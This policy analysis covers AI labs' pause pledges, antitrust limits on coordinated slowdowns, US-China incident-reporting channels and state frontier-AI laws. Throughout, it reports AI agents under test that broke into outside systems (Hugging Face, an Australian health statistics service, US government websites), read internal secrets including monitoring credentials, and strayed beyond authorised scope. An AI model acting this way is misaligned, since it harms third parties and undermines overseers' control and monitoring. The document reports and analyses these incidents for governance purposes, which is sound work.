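The pledge's effect is harder to isolate because OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and OpenAI would have tightened its security afterwards with or without a framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives enough detail to separate some of the measures by cause. Immediately after the break-in, and plainly in response to it, the company stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. After the finding on 7 August, it also required monitoring of all tool use by Astra, including outside training and tests. The framework is the more likely cause of that step, because the requirement came after the finding and applied only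 to Astra.

The two-week pause affected reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many Astra and hacking-related research tasks were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI also estimated that ongoing monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* noted that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped.

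OpenAI's framework also lagged behind events in another way. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, 11 days after it could no longer rule that level out, it was still promising the revision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI began releasing the model two days later to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers due to follow within days and the strongest hacking abilities reserved for a small group of trusted testers. The limited release came less than four weeks after OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level, which is a real but short delay in this industry.

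The later pauses had less to do with written promises, and none depended on rivals doing the same. In September, the Associated Press reported, OpenAI stopped other training and tool use by its most capable models after its agents probed US government websites. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic described its own pauses in a post on 31 August, after its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests.

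Meta's case is the weakest evidence. Mark Zuckerberg mentioned the delay in mid-September while implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as already careful. Public pressure may have influenced all three companies by then, but they gave safety and security as their reasons. It is hard to tell what they would have done in private.

Companies that had just argued against stopping alone then stopped alone for weeks. This conflicts less with their argument than it seems to, because a lab whose agents are breaking out of its own systems gains from fixing them whatever its rivals do, and it can often recover from a two-week delay. Anthropic's argument in February was about longer pauses to guard against dangers that might never affect its own business, and nothing in 2026 tested whether a company would accept such a pause.

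### Promises that depend on others

A company can promise more when the promise depends on its competitors doing the same, because it won't fall behind if they refuse. On 12 September, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* set out three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", but the post did not commit xAI to any of the steps.

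The order of the steps makes sense. A company that promises to wait if its rivals wait needs to know whether they are waiting, which evaluators inside each company could confirm. A promise that relied on them might look like this:

> We will hold any model that reaches the agreed danger level for 60 days of outside testing, as long as the four other companies have promised the same and evaluators inside each of them confirm every month that that company is keeping its promise.

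Under the exits in the older frameworks, a company stays careful until somebody proves that a rival is not. This commitment requires nothing until all five companies have joined, so one refusal leaves them all free. A better version might require 20 days of tests from each company regardless of what the others do, and the full 60 only when all five take part. Embedded evaluators would also need a right to report what they find, since a rival cannot rely on a confirmation that the company can edit.

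It is unclear how far Anthropic and OpenAI have got with admitting evaluators. In December the accord's signatories accepted deadlines for having an external auditor, but a company could hire one without giving anybody a permanent place inside. On coordination, the signatories have only promised to meet on standards, and cooperation between countries has gone no further than the US-China readouts. Neither appears to have led to an agreed slowdown.

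### What antitrust law allows

American competition law makes it harder for developers to coordinate. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, including those between competitors solely to fix prices or limit output, and weigh the benefits and harms of others case by case. If five developers agreed to release no new model before June, a court might well treat it as a limit on output. A court would probably judge a shared safety test case by case, because each company could still release a model as soon as it passed.

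A good motive does not make an agreement between competitors legal. An engineers' society banned its members from bidding against each other on price because, it said, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. AI companies that defended a joint pause by saying that competing makes them careless would be making much the same argument.

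Agreeing with competitors to delay a technology can also be an offence in itself. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting it. An AI slowdown would be meant to protect the public, a purpose the carmakers could hardly claim, but judges would still ask whether customers had lost something competition would have given them.

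A company may legally slow down by itself, even if it hopes that others will follow, but publicly offering to slow down if they do is riskier. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to tell a competitor on what terms he would end a price war. The FTC acted even though the competitor had not agreed to anything. A chief executive who announces that his company will pause for six months if three named rivals do the same could face a similar case, though the FTC might treat safety differently from prices.

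Companies have legal ways around the problem. They can lobby together for a law that slows all of them down, and can ask the Justice Department for its view of a plan before they carry it out. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow them have a defence against antitrust suits. Congress could also write an exemption. All of these except lobbying need the government's help, but the president has promised never to stifle AI, and the FTC chair suspects that the laboratories' safety campaign is a way to shut out competitors. The private suits over the companies' alleged coordination may give courts a chance to clarify the law. For now, companies can probably run joint tests lawfully, but a bare agreement to slow down would probably be illegal.

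### A customer that wanted a rule removed

Pressure to drop a rule can also come from a government that buys AI. In July 2025 the US defence department (which the administration now calls the Department of War) gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department demanded permission to use them for "all lawful purposes", and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until the afternoon of 27 February to agree.

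The department argued that the law and elected leaders should decide how the armed forces use a product, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Officials also said they had no plans for either of the uses Anthropic prohibited. Amodei replied that today's models were too unreliable to control weapons without people, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could reveal about Americans from data the government can buy. The department's principle is serious, but it is less clear why the department needed a contract that allowed two uses it had no plans for.

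Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually meant for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal for the department's classified networks. OpenAI said the agreement kept the same two limits, but the company had accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures that month. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law.

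On 24 February, two days before this refusal, Anthropic had replaced its pledge to pause. One likely explanation for why it kept its two limits but not the pledge is that it had less to lose by refusing the department. The contract was small beside the company's other revenue, although the supply-chain label threatened a good deal more, while a long pause could have lost Anthropic its place at the frontier. Giving up the limits would also have been more visible, because the department had named them and set a deadline. The pause depended on ambiguous thresholds, and Anthropic had never faced such a public decision about it.

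In November, Trump and Xi reached their understanding in Shenzhen that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Nine months earlier, the administration had punished Anthropic partly over a similar limit. That dispute was more about whether a company could impose the limit on the government than about the limit itself, and the Shenzhen understanding does not settle that question.

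## How word of an AI incident reaches the other government

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September can carry news of an incident only after someone has noticed it and passed it on. Suppose an AI agent under test at an American lab gets into a Chinese hospital's computers. An engineer has to notice, and the lab has to tell a US official. The official has to decide that Beijing should know, reach the right person there and send information that person can use. So far the two governments have agreed only that messages should pass between them.

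| Step | United States | China | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company notices | Company practice, with no general federal duty to monitor tests | Network operators must monitor their systems and keep logs for at least six months | A rule about what a company's models do to other people's systems |
| It tells its own government | State laws cover some incidents; telling federal officials is usually voluntary | Operators must report serious network incidents within hours | Clarity on whether an accident in an AI test counts |
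| An official decides that the other side should know | No published threshold | No published threshold | A shared definition of an incident |
| The other capital hears | A leaders' hotline and a defence line, neither designed for AI | The same two lines | A named office, staffed day and night |
| Someone there acts | No published procedure | No published procedure | A duty to acknowledge a message and answer questions |

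### From the laboratory to its own government

Companies can be slow to understand what their own systems are doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warning signs before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July and could have responded to them earlier. The agents also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems. These included credentials for a security monitoring tool, and a company cannot fully rely on such a tool if its agents may have the credentials for it.

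CyberScoop reports that OpenAI now says staff will get an alert within 30 minutes of a problem and that work will stop automatically if nobody resolves it. The rule is sensible, but OpenAI can change it and no other lab has to copy it.

It is hard to tell when the US government learned whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. When The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had also told the federal authorities, the FBI declined to comment. A White House official said that Kratsios, the White House science director, had received a briefing on OpenAI's disclosure, according to a news report on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. That briefing may have covered only OpenAI's public statement.

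California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the Institute for Law & AI thought it far from clear that the Hugging Face break-in would have counted as one. In California, the reports go to the state's emergency office, which "may" send them on to the federal government, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal website. A company could therefore obey the law without its report reaching the federal government.

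The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, predicted in a report on AI emergencies (CNAS, 2025) that voluntary sharing between laboratories and the federal government would probably be insufficient as the laboratories had more to lose by being open. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) goes further and calls a US-China channel pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies, because the companies have the information.

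China has stronger rules on paper. Since November 2025 its cyberspace regulator has required network operators to report serious incidents within hours. Karson and Koh point out in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the 2025 national emergency plan also puts AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But the reporting rule mainly covers harm to an operator's own network, so a Chinese laboratory whose agent had entered someone else's network might argue that it had nothing to report.

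Experts disagree about how much domestic incident reporting the two governments need before they set up a channel between them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both would need systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Karson and Koh, who work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), agree that domestic reporting is underdeveloped but would start on the channel now, because domestic reporting may take too long to mature. They are probably right to start now, because officials can exchange contacts and test messages while legislators debate reporting rules. Until companies have to report incidents, though, much of what the governments tell each other could already be in the news.

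### What would trigger a message, and who would send it

The American proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Officials could interpret that phrase to include or exclude almost any incident. Stephen Wu, an investor who gave written comments to AFP, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.

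Several specialists have described narrower triggers, partly as predictions and partly as advice. They would treat a minor intrusion quite differently.

| Who | Trigger | An American agent enters a Chinese statistics website and harms nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Triolo | An autonomous agent gets unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country | Covered |
| Kyle Chan, Brookings | Serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital | Not covered |
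| Melanie Sisson, Brookings | Accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research; separately, deliberate attacks that use AI | Probably covered, as an accident |
| Karson and Koh | A malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | Not covered |

A high threshold keeps the line clear for emergencies, but the people at each end might go years without using it. Triolo's lower threshold would give them practice, but also many messages about intrusions that did no damage. The governments could combine the two by exchanging short written notices about minor cases and calling at any hour about serious ones. Sisson wants both leaders told quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear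 crisis* reported expert warnings that the time to decide could be very short.

Bessent and He Lifeng's trade teams run the dialogue, but a message about a runaway AI agent has to reach someone who understands it. Triolo expects dedicated technical staff to handle this, perhaps in the countries' existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. On the US side, Karson and Koh suggest the State Department, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models with their developers. On the Chinese side, they suggest either the foreign ministry working with the Cyberspace Administration or the Cyberspace Administration taking the lead. They prefer civilian agencies because military contacts tend to be the first to suffer in a political dispute.

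These plans give companies only a small role, although companies will know the most about an incident. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubted whether the two governments would use the system effectively. The article listed private-sector involvement among the missing elements. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) proposes a standing dialogue with industry representatives in its working groups. Participants would agree on definitions, set notification procedures and review each incident afterwards.

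The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, puts more weight on regular contact. Its paper *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need "a habit of talking". *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly and Beall), also from the institute, describes meetings in Shanghai and Beijing to test ideas and build relationships before any official dialogue. Such meetings can help officials learn who is likely to answer honestly, but they cannot replace a duty officer.

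In Shenzhen in November, Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI risks. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, the two sides were expected to settle the channel's details within days. The leaders also agreed to draw up an "action plan" for overall relations, according to the Chinese readout quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. That plan would be a natural place to name the offices at each end of the channel. No text published by early December appears to name them.

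### How long disclosure took in 2026

Most of this year's known incidents happened before the channel existed, but their dates give some idea of how quickly there could have been anything to send through it. In each case, an AI model or agent reached outside systems, or tried to, while its developer was training or testing it. A dash means no reliable date is public.

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Who disclosed |
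|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By Hugging Face, within days; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | 16 July, with no culprit named; 21 July, with OpenAI named | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | — | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta model gets into a real system during a test | — | — | By 26 August | Meta |
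| OpenAI model enters an Australian health statistics service | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the Australian government | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents probe US government websites | Summer | — | By 25 September | OpenAI |

The Anthropic dates come from a July 2026 Anadolu Agency report, and those for the US government websites come from the Associated Press in September. If the earliest of Anthropic's cases was in April, at least 91 days passed before the public heard of it. Every developer in the table is American. A Chinese company might well report an incident only to its regulator, so the table doesn't show that Chinese models have behaved better.

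The Hugging Face incident was disclosed the fastest because the victim detected and disclosed the attack itself. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) in the same week it detected the intruders. KQED noted that the company had shut them out on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its tests. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the announcement on 16 July without realising that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July it began to investigate a break-in on its own network. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, heard that Hugging Face had already done so, and only then understood that the two incidents were the same.

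OpenAI (2026) publicly named its models on 21 July, roughly ten days after the attack began, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* pointed out. A government channel could not have shortened that delay by much, because OpenAI had only just worked out what had happened.

If the attack had hit a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have asked Washington on 17 July whether Americans were behind it. A US official could have checked with the armed forces and the intelligence agencies and honestly answered no. When OpenAI published its account four days later, Beijing would have had to decide whether Washington had lied or had not known. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, has asked how either government would assure the other in such a case that no deliberate attack was under way. A better answer would have been that the government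 did not know yet and was asking the laboratories. To give it, the official would have needed a list of laboratories to call and someone available at each of them at any hour.

Early notices are also likely to contain mistakes. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face published a fuller account on 27 July, later corrected how long the attack had lasted, and on 30 July corrected its description of third parties' role. California's law allows developers to amend their reports. Governments would need the same freedom, or officials will delay a warning until they are certain of every detail.

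### If Australia had been China

In June, a model from OpenAI, a US company, entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's individual records had been accessed, EconoTimes reported.

According to the dates given for the case, the access happened on 18 June, OpenAI discovered it in August, and the company notified the Australian government on 10 September. If these dates are right, Australia was told 84 days after the access. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to discover it, depending on the day in August, and then another 10 to 40 days to notify the government.

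Suppose the model had entered a Chinese health statistics service on the same day, and a channel between the two governments already required each to warn the other within 24 hours of a company discovering an incident. Beijing would have heard 45 to 75 days after the event, which is sooner than 84 days but still far too late to stop anything. For an incident of this kind, monitoring inside the company could save more time than any agreement between the two governments.

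Even the shorter delay would have required each step to work. OpenAI would have had to tell a federal agency, though no general federal rule required it to. An official would then have had to decide whether an intrusion with no known harm was worth a message. Under Chan's threshold, the official would probably have decided it was not, and Beijing might have learned of the intrusion months later from a newspaper.

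The timing would have been awkward too. On 8 September, as Lim and Kok recount, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, probably with their government's knowledge. Beijing called the accusation groundless. If Chinese officials had received a message two days later admitting that an American model had been inside a Chinese government system since June, they would have had every reason to use it in that dispute. Australia, an American ally, had no such dispute with the US and could deal with OpenAI directly. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, so it would have had few contacts there and probably would not have been keen to write to a Chinese ministry on its own.

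A warning would still have been worth sending. Chinese administrators could have checked the service for changes and looked for the same intruder elsewhere. If they had already found signs of an intrusion in June, they could have stopped treating it as the work of American spies, provided they believed the explanation. They would have been more likely to believe it if the warning had arrived before they complained.

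### Reasons to keep quiet

An incident often reveals a weakness, as when the agents that broke into Hugging Face used flaws that the software's makers did not yet know about. If Washington described such a flaw to Beijing before it was fixed, Chinese hackers could use it against anyone else running the same software. Beijing would face the same risk in warning Washington, and neither government is likely to assume that a warning will stay with the office that receives it. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

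Warning another government also means admitting fault. Hugging Face's chief executive said on the day OpenAI came forward that he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. A foreign minister under pressure at home might be less generous, and could publish the admission or ask for compensation. The company might also face lawsuits in its own country. Al-Sayed raises the opposite worry, that messages between states would make an incident look like a diplomatic matter and hide the failure of the company that caused it. A private warning need not replace a public report on the company, but officials who want to avoid embarrassment may be tempted to let it.

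Competition is another obstacle to sharing details. OpenAI disclosed in its account of the July events that one of the models involved was an unreleased prototype, more capable than the one it was selling. A rival could learn from a detailed notice what a laboratory had built, months before the public saw it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes such details more sensitive. Companies may also report less to their own government if they expect it to pass the report on to Beijing.

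A short, standard message would remove some of these objections. It can leave out how the agents got in and what the model can do:

> On 20 July, an American company told us that AI agents under test had entered the computers listed below between 11 and 13 July. The agents have stopped. We know of no US government agency that directed them. Please tell us by 22 July if you see further activity from the same sources. We will correct this notice as we learn more.

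The hardest part of the message to rely on is the government's statement that it did not direct the act. Karson and Koh would keep arguments about blame out of the channel and handle clearly hostile acts elsewhere. That makes the channel easier to agree on, but in the first hours of an incident the recipient mostly wants to know whether the act was hostile. A government that had ordered an attack could send the same denial, so the recipient has to judge it by the sender's record.

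The message also gives the recipient little information to act on. Hugging Face's responders had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, and commercial American models refused to help because the logs contained real attack commands. The company instead used an open-weight model from Z.ai, in Beijing. Chinese responders would want addresses, times and traces to search for. The sender can usually provide these in a later message without explaining the flaw.

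Staying silent is also risky, because the victim may find out anyway, as Hugging Face did within days. The better a country is at detecting intruders, the more dangerous it is to say nothing to its government, since an unexplained accident looks much like an attack.

### Which earlier lines governments used

#### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams by messenger, and the ambassador later recalled praying that the messenger would not stop on the way. Ruhl (2024) tells this story in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line the following year. The line used teleprinters rather than telephones, and operators tested it every hour.

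Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to investigate, so that nobody would mistake them for an attack on Egypt. The message explained something alarming that the other side could see for itself, as a good warning about an AI agent would. It also helped that both leaders feared the same thing and received messages almost directly.

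Al-Sayed examines a later precedent, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987. The centers work around the clock and exchange notices in a set format under arms control agreements. Staff who send routine notices every week do not have to learn the procedure in a crisis. But each government reports on its own forces, which it controls and understands. For an AI notice, an official may have to rely on an engineer at a private company who is still guessing at what happened.

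#### The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972

American and Soviet warships used to follow each other so closely that some collided. In 1972 the two navies agreed on signals and on rules against dangerous manoeuvres, including mock attacks. If a captain broke the rules, the other navy complained through its attaché, and officers from both sides met each year to review the cases. The complaints and meetings continued through most of the tension of the early 1980s. Dangerous encounters became less common, though other changes at sea may have contributed.

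The agreement was useful to both navies even when their governments were hardly speaking. Captains didn't want their ships rammed, and the officers at the review meetings knew the subject and stayed out of politics. AI engineers similarly share an interest in knowing how agents escape control. However, the owner of a server often has to guess who is attacking it, whereas a destroyer captain can see which ship is about to hit his.

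#### The lines between Washington and Beijing

The record between the United States and China is much worse. Their leaders have had a hotline since 1998. Karson and Koh write that calls on it went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again in April 2001, when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American plane's 24 crew members for 11 days while diplomats negotiated the wording of a letter of regret.

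The defence line opened in 2008, so it could not have helped in 2001. In 2020, according to reports Ruhl cites, America's top military officer used it to reassure a Chinese counterpart who feared a surprise attack. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing refused a call from the US defence secretary. Even when both sides want to talk, a call on the defence line needs 48 hours' notice. The whole attack on Hugging Face could have been over within that time.

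The silence has several likely causes. A Chinese official may not dare to speak before the leadership has settled its position, and refusing a call is a way to show anger. Chinese officers have also suspected that reliable emergency lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to patrol close to China. The last cause hardly applies to a laboratory accident, but the other two do, especially in the first hours.

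Godek and Elmgren model their AI dialogue on a 1998 agreement on military safety at sea, because it shows that the US and China can sustain regular talks on a narrow subject. However, China cancelled those talks in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they did not resume until 2024.

Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the two sides need only recognise that they are vulnerable to the same things for the proposed system to work, and don't have to trust each other first. He wants named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures. That is a reasonable basis for setting up a line, but whether a Chinese official answers it during an incident depends more on whether anyone has given that official permission in advance.

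#### The nuclear accident convention of 1986

After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told its neighbours nothing for two days. It admitted the accident on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radioactivity. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others "forthwith" if an accident may send dangerous amounts of radioactivity across a border. The United States and China both belong to it, so they are already legally required to warn each other of some accidents at civilian nuclear plants.

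Governments have seldom had to use the convention because such accidents are rare. Japan reported the 2011 Fukushima accident to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but by then it was already on television worldwide. In the autumn of 2017, instruments across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied being the source. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm people's health, so Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to report. An AI reporting threshold that depended on proof of serious harm would let governments avoid reporting on the same grounds.

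Neighbouring countries can measure radioactive fallout and use wind patterns to trace its source. An AI agent can leave many traces on a victim's computers without revealing which laboratory it came from, so a government that has lost track of an agent has a better chance of keeping that secret.

The convention's most easily copied rule requires each member to name a contact point that is available at all hours. The United States and China have both done this for nuclear accidents. To do the same for AI, each would need to send the other a letter naming an office and a phone number that someone answers day and night.

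## Laws that make a company keep its word

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to write and publish safety frameworks and follow them, or risk a fine. The law turns a voluntary framework into a legal duty, but each company still decides most of what its framework contains, including how much risk is acceptable. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same approach.

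### How SB 53 works

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Only large developers must have a framework, but all frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents.

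A framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it protects model weights and how it uses outside assessors. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

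SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of the ten subjects. A company that promises 60 days of outside tests takes on more legal risk than one that promises outside tests "where appropriate", so company lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording. The law partly makes up for this by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer follows its framework, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

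SB 53 penalises a company for ignoring its own safety framework, but the company can weaken that framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore replace its pledge to pause, as it did in February 2026, without breaking this law.

A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the time it deploys a new frontier model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. If this rule had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, Google probably could not have waited three weeks to publish a report, even though it called the release experimental.

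Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone or leads to a catastrophe. Without such harm, an incident counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe by doing so.

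While considering the bill, legislators narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also reduced the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much every 26 minutes. The total could be much larger if a court counted every model or missed report as a separate violation, but the law does not explain how to count them. Only the attorney general can sue. A company might worry more about a lawsuit than about the fine, because the state could obtain its internal documents and question its executives under oath.

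But the state first has to find out about the breach. Large developers send it confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. SB 53 also protects employees who manage the most serious risks if they report a danger or a violation. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This protection is most useful for promises that only insiders can check, such as OpenAI's promise of computing power. Employees in other roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

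California does not appear to have fined any developer in the law's first 11 months.

### What New York and Illinois changed

| Law | Main duty | Who is covered | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | Developers above 10^26 operations; the framework duty applies only to those with revenue above $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
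| New York RAISE Act | The same, but report incidents within 72 hours | The same thresholds | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | The same thresholds; only large developers need audits | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | The same as New York, including for having no audit |
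| California SB 813 | None for developers; auditors can apply for a special status | Auditors that want the status | 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 May 2027 | Loss of the status |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register and meet standards of independence | Anyone conducting audits needed for compliance with state law | Compulsory registration from 1 January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |

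New York's 72-hour reporting period can start as soon as a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules, so New York may be able to fill some gaps without new legislation.

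The RAISE Act originally allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. An amendment cut both limits by 90 per cent, to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul had reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

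Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The company and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company cannot make payment depend on the audit's result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, would also have given auditors access to all materials they reasonably needed, including unredacted ones.

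The Illinois law requires the company to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the White House accord, the auditor's findings go only to the company and its board committee.

An Illinois auditor will check whether a company complied with the law and followed its own framework. If that framework is weak, the company could get a clean report on a dangerous model. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, and can remove trade secrets and security details before the state sees the report. Even so, the Illinois audit is much harder to fake or suppress than an audit under the accord.

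### California's rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work and from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit.

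SB 813 creates a voluntary status, the independent verification organisation, for auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called these organisations "effectively super-auditors" because they could judge whether a model does better than the legal minimum. If somebody sues over harm caused by a model, the developer could benefit from such an audit, which is relevant to the case but does not settle it. According to Mondaq, exactly what this means is unclear.

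On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to put both laws into effect sooner. The preamble to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols. Officials must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the auditor register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The accord's signatories agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, four months before California's criteria are due.

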